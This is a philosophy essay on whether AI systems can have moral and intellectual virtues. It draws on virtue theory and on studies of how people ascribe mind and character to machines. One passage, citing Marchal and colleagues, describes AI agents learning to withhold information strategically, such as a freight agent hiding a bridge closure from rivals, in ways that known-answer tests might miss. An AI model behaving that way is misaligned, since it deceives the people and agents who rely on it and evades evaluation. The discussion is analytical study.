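In *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver argues that a moral virtue is simply a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. She argues partly from virtues that seem to involve ignorance. A modest surgeon may sincerely think she is less skilled than she is, and her colleagues may like her more for it. If this kind of modesty is a virtue, a virtuous person doesn't always need an accurate view of things.

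Another of Driver's examples is Huckleberry Finn, who protects his friend Jim, a runaway slave, although he believes this is wrong. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* discusses an objection, associated with the philosopher Michael Slote, that people admire Huck only because they assume he wants to help his friend. They would think less of him if he were trying to spite his aunt. The case is therefore good evidence that a virtuous person can have false moral beliefs, but poor evidence that motives don't matter.

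Hartman (2015) explains in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck* that, on Driver's account, the good a virtue produces is the flourishing of beings in the moral community. A virtue may sometimes do harm as long as it regularly does more good. Driver thinks all actual human moral virtues involve good intentions, because people who aim at something good usually bring it about. But she doesn't think moral virtue requires good intentions, and she applies the concept to other species too.

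To test this, Driver imagines a species called Mutors, whose children live twice as long if someone beats them at the age of 5.57 years. A few Mutors intensely want to beat children of exactly that age, and do so purely for enjoyment. On Driver's account, their disposition is a moral virtue. She admits it doesn't seem like one, but suggests that this is because humans who enjoy hurting children do great harm. She also points out that parents want the doctor who is best at giving vaccinations, even if he only does it for the money.

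Hartman replies that the parents' choice shows only that the doctor's disposition is useful. Driver herself describes someone who smells so good that quarrels die down whenever he enters a room, and she denies that this is a moral virtue because it isn't psychological. Hartman recommends changing Driver's account to count what a trait would do if things were slightly different, as well as what it actually does. The beaters do good only because of a quirk of Mutor biology, and they would carry on if beatings stopped helping, whereas a kind Mutor would stop.

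Even with this change, the account could allow machines to have moral virtues. Suppose a hospital system rings patients the day after they go home. If a patient sounds confused about her tablets, it explains them again, and if she still isn't coping, it sends a nurse. Patients recover better with the system, and it works just as well when the hospital changes its staff or budget. If the system's disposition to help patients in this way is a psychological trait, Driver would have reason to call it a moral virtue, whether or not the system cares about anyone.

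A functionalist would probably accept that the disposition is psychological, since it works by interpreting what patients say, which a pleasant smell doesn't do. Someone who thinks machines have no minds would disagree, but she would also have to deny that machines have beliefs, including the apt beliefs that Sosa counts as knowledge. Her objection therefore applies to both cells in the top row.

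Deciding whether the system does enough good is more complicated than marking its answers, because people have to settle more before they can measure anything. In the handbook chapter *Consequentialism and Virtue*, Hartman and Bronson set out twelve choices that someone with an outcome-based view has to make. Reliabilists also have to make choices, such as how much weight to give errors and which questions to count together.

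### Clockwork courage

Okamoto's *Clockwork Courage* (2023) also defends moral virtue in machines, but starts from Aristotle's view that virtues are traits human beings need in order to flourish. Robots don't aim at a happy life, so a robot's excellence, like a hammer's, may lie only in doing its job well. Okamoto replies that doing the job well can include treating people well, because robots affect human well-being and people therefore want ethical limits in them. He calls the resulting traits "virtual virtues". A robot soldier that its colleagues could rely on in difficulties would have at least a clockwork kind of courage.

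This reply works only if the robot's job is a good one. A robot that collected illegal debts by frightening pensioners might do its job superbly. Okamoto partly guards against such cases by holding that virtual virtues, like Aristotle's, form a unity, so a virtuous robot must judge well in every situation, not just be skilled at one task such as sniping. The debt collector would fail this test, but every machine might fail it too, because judging well in every situation sounds like practical wisdom. Driver's standard is easier to meet because it requires only a single trait that regularly does good.

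Okamoto also answers an objection from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who imagines a virtuous robot clown. It invents new tricks and is generous to its human colleagues, but its owners will never let it resign, which looks like slavery. Okamoto replies that human virtue aims at the happiness of the virtuous person, whereas a virtual virtue aims at the happiness of the people around the robot. A robot could therefore have virtual virtues without being capable of happiness or of being wronged. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the clown can't be happy, and its owners would need some other way to find out whether it can.

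Okamoto points out that Driver's account would also allow courageous robots, and lists Roger Crisp as another philosopher who values virtue for its consequences. Crisp's later article with Constantinescu nevertheless denies that present or foreseeable machines can be virtuous. The robots' courage is very similar to the machine humility that Marchal and colleagues define by what it does, so someone who accepts functional humility needs a special reason to reject functional courage.

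### Sorting virtues by motive

If moral and intellectual virtues are both traits that do good, something else has to distinguish them. In *The Conflation of Moral and Epistemic Virtue*, Driver (2003) calls the difficulty of keeping them apart the conflation problem. She distinguishes them by the goods they produce, which are truth, or at least justified belief, for the person who has an intellectual virtue, and well-being for others in the case of a moral virtue. She rejects distinguishing them by motive because she thinks motives don't explain what makes either kind valuable.

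Wilson (2017), in *Avoiding the Conflation of Moral and Intellectual Virtues*, argues that motives distinguish the two kinds of virtue. On his view, intellectual virtues share a motivation for what Zagzebski called "cognitive contact with reality", while moral virtues involve the motivations characteristic of kindness and justice. Courage can therefore be moral or intellectual, depending on its motive. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child shows moral courage, and a chemist who risks her career to find out whether an unpopular theory is true shows intellectual courage. A bank robber who keeps his nerve may show neither kind.

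On Wilson's view, nobody can tell from the hospital system's results whether its virtue is intellectual or moral. It gets the facts about tablets right and makes patients better, but if it has no motives, it has neither kind of virtue. The tumour classifier would lack intellectual virtue for the same reason. If researchers found something in the hospital system that functioned as a motive, they would still have to work out whether it was directed at knowing how patients are or at their wellbeing. Wilson's view therefore supports the parity argument's claim that both kinds of virtue require a motive.

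Driver's complaint about motives still has some force. People encourage children to be helpful because help relieves distress, and they wouldn't if helping never did anyone any good. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* credits this point to David Hume, who dismissed the "monkish virtues" because they benefit nobody, however pure the monk's motives. But consequences seem much less important when people judge an individual. Suppose the devil keeps trying to hurt a woman, and God turns every attempt to her advantage. The devil is still vicious even though he regularly makes her better off.

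The paper's solution is that these answer different questions. Consequences help settle which dispositions people should encourage, and motives settle whether a particular person who behaves that way is virtuous. A grocer who is honest only because it is good for business, but who wouldn't harm anyone for profit, has a "non-vicious" disposition, a middle category between virtue and vice. His disposition is permissible and useful, but it doesn't earn him the praise that virtue deserves.

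Many machines might belong in this middle category. A system resembles the honest grocer if it helps people and its training keeps it from harming them even when harm would earn a reward. The paper is about moral virtue, but the same division applies to inquiry. Everyone has good reason to encourage careful checking, but a system that checks carefully without caring about truth would have a useful disposition, not a full intellectual virtue. This standard is more even-handed than the one in the numbered argument, because a machine gets credit for its results in both fields and its motives matter in both.

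### The Truth Scrooge and Mr Fezziwig

On Driver's way of sorting virtues, an information system could have a moral virtue more easily than an intellectual one, which is the opposite of what the argument concludes. A chatbot with no beliefs might give people true answers that improve their lives. It gains no truth for itself, so on her account its excellence isn't intellectual. But it does benefit others, so its excellence is moral if its disposition counts as a psychological trait.

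Most people would probably take this as a reason to doubt that intellectual virtue is only about gaining truth for oneself. Carter and Church give another reason in *On Epistemic Consequentialism and the Virtue Conflation Problem*. They imagine Veriticus, the Truth Scrooge of Victorian London, who hoards truths as his cousin Ebenezer hoards money. He shares a truth only if the other person gives him three others in return. He has more true beliefs than anyone else in the city, so on Driver's account he could be a model of intellectual virtue.

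Carter and Church compare Veriticus, who hoards his knowledge, with a man who is just as good at finding things out but shares them freely. The generous man seems to have the better intellectual character, though both have gained the same amount of truth. One could object that Veriticus is only morally worse. Carter and Church answer that he would still be open to intellectual criticism if he used his knowledge to relieve famines. This is plausible if intellectual criticism takes account of everyone's knowledge, since his hoarding leaves the rest of London more ignorant. It won't convince someone who thinks intellectual criticism concerns only how well he uses his own mind.

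Some real cases are less extreme. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, whom Carter and Church cite, criticise James Watson and Francis Crick for their attitude to Linus Pauling, their rival in the race to find the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick worried that Pauling might see X-ray photographs that would help him, and were relieved when his model turned out to contain a mistake. Carter and Church allow that competition may be good for science as a whole, but think it can still bring out intellectual vices in individual scientists.

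Machines could behave like Veriticus too. Marchal and colleagues warn that when many AI agents deal with one another, some may learn that withholding information is the best way to reach their goals. For example, an agent that books freight for one company might discover that a bridge is closed and keep quiet so that rival lorries get stuck. It would be just as accurate, and a tester who only asked it questions with known answers might miss the problem. But if a model is silent because its owner put it behind a paywall, the owner is the one being stingy.

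An obvious response to the Truth Scrooge is that intellectual virtues produce truth for other people. Carter and Church reply with Mr Fezziwig, Ebenezer's kindly old employer, who works in the evenings as a university's Associate Dean of Information Distribution. He connects thousands of people with knowledge and helps students think critically, but he is too busy to look after his own mind and remains ignorant, gullible and short-sighted. On this view, Fezziwig is a model of intellectual virtue, which Carter and Church find just as hard to accept.

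Fezziwig is a better comparison than Veriticus for many information systems. A library catalogue, for example, helps many people learn things but knows nothing itself. Part of what seems wrong with Fezziwig is that he neglected a mind he could have improved, and this criticism doesn't apply to a catalogue, which has no mind. His gullibility matters more, because if someone slips a forged report into the files, he will pass it on to everybody. So even a system whose only purpose is to inform the public needs some of the abilities Fezziwig lacks, such as noticing when a report contradicts its own figures.

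Carter and Church accept that Veriticus and Fezziwig may each have some intellectual virtues, and they say that Fezziwig needs real skill to spread information so well. But they deny that either man is a model of intellectual virtue. Their cases therefore only slightly weaken the modest claim that a reliable machine can have one intellectual virtue, and are stronger evidence against the idea that a long record of true answers, or of well-informed users, would make a machine intellectually virtuous overall.

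A third option is to count everyone's true beliefs, including the possessor's. Jarczewski and Riggs, in *Socializing Virtue Epistemology*, suggest that reliabilists can make this change fairly easily, because nothing in their definition of virtue limits the benefit to one person. The change is harder for responsibilists who hold that a virtue is valuable because it helps its possessor flourish, since they have to explain how teaching others improves the teacher's own life. Jarczewski and Riggs offer some explanations, such as that people depend on a well-informed community for much of what they know. This explanation doesn't apply to a machine that has no life to go well or badly, because it would gain nothing from such a community.

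Carter and Church object to the third option with a Truth Scrooge who becomes generous after a difficult night and ends up with one fewer true belief than the old Scrooge. They say that anyone who simply counts true beliefs must prefer the old Scrooge. But they count only what each man learns for himself. If the old Scrooge has 10,000 true beliefs, and the reformed one has 9,999 but teaches 500 neighbours one new truth each, then counting everyone's beliefs correctly favours the reformed Scrooge, by 10,499 to 10,000.

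The objection is stronger if every letter the reformed Scrooge sends gets lost in the post. His generosity then produces nothing, yet he still seems to have improved. Someone who follows Hartman could answer that Scrooge's letters would easily have arrived in other circumstances, and that those circumstances count too. Fezziwig is a bigger problem for the third option, because if he teaches enough people, the total will be high however little he knows himself.

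### Honesty and intellectual generosity

Driver says that her distinction between benefiting oneself and benefiting others explains why honesty is a moral virtue even though it gives other people justified beliefs. Kawall (2002), in *Other–Regarding Epistemic Virtues*, instead counts honesty as an intellectual virtue. He thinks that members of a community of inquirers should help it to gain knowledge, and that honesty is an intellectual virtue because it tends to do so. The other virtues he proposes include patience, creativity and integrity, which involves refusing to misuse one's standing as an expert. According to Jarczewski and Riggs, he also thinks people have duties to develop the skills of a good teacher and a good listener.

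Other philosophers distinguish two kinds of honesty by motive. Byerly (2022) compares several accounts in *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*. In Christian Miller's, an honest person is reliably disposed not to distort the facts as she sees them, and has good motives for this. Nathan King adds that an intellectually honest person avoids distortion because she values truth for its own sake, while a morally honest person may do so out of respect or kindness. In *Honesty as a Virtue* (2018), Wilson gives honesty a distinct motive, a deep desire to avoid deception, and asks when that makes it a moral virtue.

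A mechanic might tell a customer that his brakes will last another year, though she could have sold him new ones. She may hate to see anyone believe something false, or she may not want him to waste his money, and probably both are true. Her honesty can be intellectual and moral at once, and the customer can't tell from her advice how much each motive contributed.

This makes honesty a good test of whether people treat the two kinds of virtue equally. Suppose a garage's AI system gives customers the same truthful advice. If reliable truthfulness is enough to make the system intellectually honest, it is hard to see why the same behaviour, which also saves people money, isn't enough to make it morally honest. If moral honesty requires respect for the customer, then by King's standard intellectual honesty requires valuing the truth, and the system may have neither kind of honesty.

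Miller's phrase "as the agent sees them" also means that honesty is different from accuracy, since an honest mechanic can be wrong about the brakes. To test an AI system's honesty, a tester has to compare what it tells people with what it has worked out for itself, as Liang and colleagues did when they compared a model's claims with its confidence. Checking the system's answers only against the facts measures its reliability, so the ease of measuring reliability doesn't make honesty much easier to measure.

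Byerly describes a more demanding virtue, intellectual transparency, which is a tendency to share one's perspective faithfully with inquirers to help them gain knowledge or understanding. It takes skill in knowing one's own mind and in explaining it. Marchal and colleagues report that language models often have an inaccurate picture of what they know and tend to be overconfident, though the studies they cite for overconfidence date from 2020 to 2023. Modesty in Driver's sense, which involves underrating oneself, would not solve this problem. It may make a surgeon a pleasant colleague, but a model that underrates its own diagnoses gives doctors a false reason to ignore them.

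Intellectual generosity is also both an epistemic and a moral virtue. Roberts and Wood define it as a disposition to give intellectual goods "freely, gladly, and without calculation of repayment". An AI system could give freely and without calculating repayment, but "gladly" seems to describe a feeling. So an intellectual virtue can require feeling, which was supposed to make moral virtues harder to ascribe to machines. An outcome-based account of intellectual generosity would drop the gladness requirement, but the same kind of account could drop it from ordinary generosity too.

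Generosity with truth is also unusual because the giver keeps what she gives. Ebenezer has one coin fewer after giving one away, while Veriticus could tell all of London where the treasure is buried and still know where it is. People who share knowledge usually give up time or an advantage over others. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day gives up neither, so the number of its answers is poor evidence of generosity. Sharing information when silence would help it reach its goal would be better evidence. Marchal and colleagues suggest training agents to do this by penalising those that succeed by misleading a person or another agent. If the training worked, it would be odd to say that it had improved only the agents' intellectual character.

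### Differences that might remain

Some differences between the two kinds of virtue might remain even if people apply the same account to both. For example, intellectual virtues include simple abilities. Reliabilists count a good memory as a virtue, and a machine can have one without having anything like a character. Driver counts only character traits as moral virtues, so the two accounts in the top row of the table don't set quite the same standard.

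But some moral abilities are simple too. Some nurses can hear from a patient's voice that he is in more pain than he admits. If a good memory is a virtue because it helps people to reach the truth, this ability could be a virtue because it helps them to relieve suffering. A torturer could also use it, but that doesn't disqualify it any more than a liar's need for a good memory disqualifies memory. People could call both abilities virtues or neither, and either way the difference would disappear.

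The second possible difference is that an ulterior motive seems to spoil kindness more than carefulness. This is true of those two traits, but it may not be true of moral and epistemic virtues in general. A tax inspector who treats rich and poor alike because she wants a promotion seems fair, even if nobody would call her kind. Similarly, an inquirer who only wants a fee may be careful but lack the desire for truth or understanding that Baehr requires. So without pure motives, fairness might be about as easy for a machine to achieve as carefulness, and kindness about as hard as a love of truth.

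Outcomes might also make a difference, because it can take much longer to find out whether an action did good than whether an answer is true. A chatbot's statement that a bridge opened in 1932 is true or false whatever anyone does with it, but whether its advice to leave a job did good may depend on the next ten years. Driver accepts that honesty might not be a moral virtue if it turned out not to have the good effects people expect. A machine's moral virtue could therefore depend on events that no tester can foresee.

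This difference is large for remembering and calculating, but smaller for informing people. A patient who asks whether she can take aspirin with her other tablets may learn nothing from 300 true statements about aspirin. A good answer gives her the one that matters in words she can follow, so its success depends on what she needs and what happens after she reads it. Someone who counts sharing knowledge as an intellectual virtue has to measure these effects as well.

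Finally, people may be owed concern, as they may be owed remorse, in a way that truth isn't. A woman whose friend comforts her only out of habit can complain that he doesn't care about her. This is probably the best reason for keeping different standards, on which moral virtue requires real concern but intellectual virtue doesn't. It doesn't depend on any general theory of what virtues are.

It applies much less to honesty and intellectual generosity, because these also involve other people. A patient may feel let down if she learns that the hospital's system comforted her without caring how she was. She may feel the same if she learns that it told her the truth only because lying would have lowered its score.

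## How readily people ascribe knowledge and good character to machines

A driver may call a satnav clever for avoiding a traffic jam, and a lonely man may call a chatbot kind after a long conversation. Intellectual virtues are easier to ascribe to AI in the psychological sense if people are generally more willing to call machines knowledgeable or careful than kind or just, whether or not machines actually have these virtues.

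### Virtue and vice in five domains

In *Artificial virtue*, Patrick Gamez, Daniel Shank and their colleagues tested whether people are willing to attribute moral character to machines. Participants read about a human or an AI agent acting virtuously or viciously, then judged how virtuous or vicious the agent was. The situations concerned truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour, each of which has its own virtue in Aristotle's ethics, such as courage for fear.

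Participants ascribed virtues and vices to the AI agents, but more weakly than to the humans. They would give a generous AI less credit than a generous person, and would see a dishonest AI as less vicious than a dishonest person.

This discount doesn't show that intellectual virtues are easier to ascribe. People might discount a machine's open-mindedness as heavily as its generosity, and Aristotle placed moral virtues in all five domains, though one of them, truth, is close to intellectual honesty.

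### Agency and experience

The discount may have to do with how people perceive minds. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) describes online surveys in which people compared 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs for one question, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys, which together covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements.

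They then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across characters and found two groups. They named these Experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and Agency, which includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Kismet scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about the same as a dead person on experience.

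People may be readier to ascribe competence to a machine than moral feeling because they grant robots agency fairly freely but hardly grant them experience at all. Memory and thought belong with agency, while compassion and guilt seem to require experience. Someone who sees the robot Kismet as a planner without feelings might well call it knowledgeable but not kind.

However, one of the 18 capacities was morality, which the survey described as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". Morality followed agency much more closely than experience (the loadings, which measure how closely a capacity follows each dimension, were 0.93 and 0.35). So the prediction may hold for compassion but not for justice, which people might expect from a being with self-control and no feelings. Kismet was also the only machine among the 13 characters. Ratings of God, whom many respondents presumably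 thought was very good and never felt hunger, may account for much of the link between morality and agency.

Shank, North and colleagues (2021) tested the connection with machines directly in *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence*. They ran two experiments, with 613 and 584 participants, on the same five domains, and again found weaker judgements of virtue and vice for AI. Both dimensions of how people perceived the agent's mind explained some of this difference, but experience explained more.

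This supports the original prediction and needn't conflict with the 2007 survey, because people may believe a robot can tell right from wrong while doubting that it has a good character. The evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence for the discount, because the experimenters chose whether the agent was a human or an AI but not how much feeling participants saw in it. Someone who decides that an agent is generous may then suppose that it has feelings. In exploratory analyses, character judgements also differed between the five domains, so honesty may not follow the same pattern as courage.

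### A responsible car and a knowledgeable chatbot

Ladak and colleagues had 975 people in the United States rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. Each person rated 13 of the 26.

| What participants rated | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and self-control) | 21.9 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39.4 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 93.7 |
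| Experience (pain and pleasure) | 4.9 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 16.9 (Jennie) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency (how wrong it would be for it to harm someone, and how responsible it would be for a bad outcome) | 23.2 (Roomba) | 54.6 (a Tesla Full Self-Driving car) | 94.3 |

As in 2007, people saw more agency than experience in machines, and they thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated the machines even higher on moral agency, where the Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee.

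That doesn't mean they thought well of the Tesla's character, because the questions were about harm and responsibility, and people can hold a machine responsible for an accident without thinking it capable of kindness. A car can kill a pedestrian, while a program that plays Diplomacy can only betray its allies on the board. This may be why Cicero came first for agency but fairly low for moral agency.

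*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers knowledge more directly than studies of planning and self-control do. In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12.

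The researchers grouped the capacities by how people's ratings of them correlated, which put "knowing things" in the cognitive group and "holding beliefs" in the emotional one. In August 2025, 604 new participants rated ten of the capacities. The five cognitive ones, including knowing things, remembering things and reasoning, averaged 5.22, while the five from the emotional group, including holding beliefs, having thoughts and having intentions, averaged 2.19. These averages don't isolate knowing or believing, but they suggest that many people think a language model knows things without believing them.

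Most philosophers would find this odd, since they hold that knowing something requires believing it. Chen's participants may have used "know" loosely, as people do when they say that a satnav knows the way.

People also use the word "know" loosely about one another. In research announced on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, more than half of participants ascribed knowledge even of false propositions when the belief was strong. Only about a quarter did so when the proposition was true and well justified but the belief was weak. If people look for conviction when they ascribe knowledge to humans, it is more surprising that they ascribe it to machines, which they think have hardly any beliefs. They may judge a person's knowledge by how sure the person is, and a machine's by whether it has the information.

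Chen and colleagues also tested whether people act on a model's answers. The August participants each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of an invented model called Theta. Their answers agreed with Theta's 71% of the time when Theta was right and 80% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed 85% of the time when Theta's explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer, so participants were unlikely to catch Theta's factual errors. Still, their reliance on the model depended on its coherence rather than its accuracy.

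### Moral advice from an unnamed source

Some evidence seems to go against the idea that people ascribe less virtue to machines than to humans. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, without revealing which were which. The evaluations were ten pairs of answers explaining why certain actions were right or wrong, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*. Participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher than the humans' on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

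But people who don't know that a machine wrote a passage are judging the writing, and may imagine a thoughtful person behind it, so they aren't ascribing virtue to a machine. In the experiments by Shank and his colleagues, participants knew which agents were AIs and gave them less credit. Knowing that an agent is a machine may therefore lower people's judgments of it more than anything the machine does, though the two kinds of experiment differ in too many ways to settle this.

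*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends partly on how intelligent it seems, which its voice can affect. It adds that people may still be reluctant if they think the system can't fully think and feel. If seeming intelligent makes people more willing to trust a machine on moral questions, ascribing intellectual virtues to it could lead them to ascribe moral ones, and the difference in how readily they ascribe the two would shrink as machines came to seem more intelligent.

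A chatbot's manner also affects how people judge its character. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants tended to think a warm chatbot more capable of moral emotions, and more trustworthy, when little was at stake, but this pattern changed sharply when the stakes were high. Similarly, a friend's cheerful tone may seem caring in a chat about a parking fine but would be alarming at a hospital bedside.

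### How to compare the two kinds of virtue

None of these studies directly compares intellectual virtues with moral ones. They compare humans with machines on moral traits, or mental capacities with one another. A mental capacity such as memory is different from a character trait such as open-mindedness. Chen and colleagues also had no human control group, so their results can't show whether people rate machines differently than they would a human stranger.

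A better experiment would pair each intellectual virtue with a similar moral one. In one story, a reviewer assessing two rival theories gives a full hearing to the one she had argued against. In another, a manager sharing out overtime gives a fair share to an employee who has criticised her. Both show fairness, one intellectual and one moral. Researchers could do the same with courage and generosity, and write each story in four versions, with a human or an AI system behaving well or badly. Before the main experiment, a separate group would rate the stories to check that the good behaviour in each pair seemed equally difficult and useful.

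The human versions matter because people may find one trait easier to recognise in anyone. Suppose participants read about good behaviour and then give these average ratings for fairness, from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| Trait | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness to a theory | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Fairness to an employee | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The AI gets a higher rating for intellectual fairness than for moral fairness, but so does the human, and by the same amount, so the difference would not need an explanation specific to machines. Subtracting the intellectual gap between the human and the AI from the moral gap gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the AI's rating for fairness to an employee were 2.7, the moral gap would be 2.5 and the result would be 1.0, which would be good evidence that people are especially reluctant to ascribe moral virtue to machines.

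The experiment should also include simple abilities, both intellectual, such as remembering names, and moral, such as hearing pain in someone's voice. The numbered argument compares an intellectual ability with a moral character trait, so any difference might arise because people ascribe abilities to machines more readily than character traits, rather than intellectual virtues more readily than moral ones.

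Finally, participants should explain what they meant. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judge AI by a utilitarian standard, based on results, but give more weight to intentions when they judge humans. If so, someone who calls both managers fair may mean that the AI shared out the overtime well and that the woman tried to be just. The two ratings would then measure different things on the same scale. Researchers could follow up by asking participants whether the agent cared about being fair or only acted as though it did.

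### Whether the ascriptions are correct

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure people's opinions, which can change when the machines don't. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to watch a video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". People who watched it gave average ratings of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 in the other groups. All the participants were rating the same technology, so at least some of them must have misjudged it.

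*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a study in which phrases such as "I might be wrong" made people more likely to attribute conscious experience to a language model. Such phrases are a typical sign of intellectual humility, and a developer can add them to every reply with one line of instructions. If they make people think that a model is conscious, they may also make people more likely to think it is kind, even though its concern for others has not changed.

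The wording of the question matters too. Ladak and colleagues mention a representative American survey in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT is sentient, while another study found that most American participants ascribed at least some form of conscious experience to language models. The second measure includes anyone who isn't certain that the models have no conscious experience.

People who ascribe mental states to machines may not mean it literally. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses the idea that two people can ascribe the same mental states to a robot, and so make the same predictions, although only one of them thinks those states are real. If a robot vacuum cleaner turns back at the top of the stairs, both may say that it doesn't want to fall. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions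 and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them. A survey that records only what people say will wrongly count these users as believing that the systems have mental states.

People's ascriptions are better evidence about what virtue words mean. If most people called an AI manager fair, insisted that they meant it literally, and denied that it cared about anyone, that would be a reason to doubt that fairness, in the ordinary sense, requires a good motive. It would count against premise 4, at least for fairness. A philosopher could still argue that the ordinary idea is confused, or that another idea of fairness is more useful.

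People's attitudes do matter directly on "relational" views, which hold that whether something belongs to the moral community depends on how others relate to it. Gamez and his colleagues point out that, on these views, machines that people treat as virtuous would belong, even if people judge them less virtuous than humans. But belonging to a community isn't the same as having a good character. A village may trust its treasurer and praise his honesty for 20 years while he steals from it.
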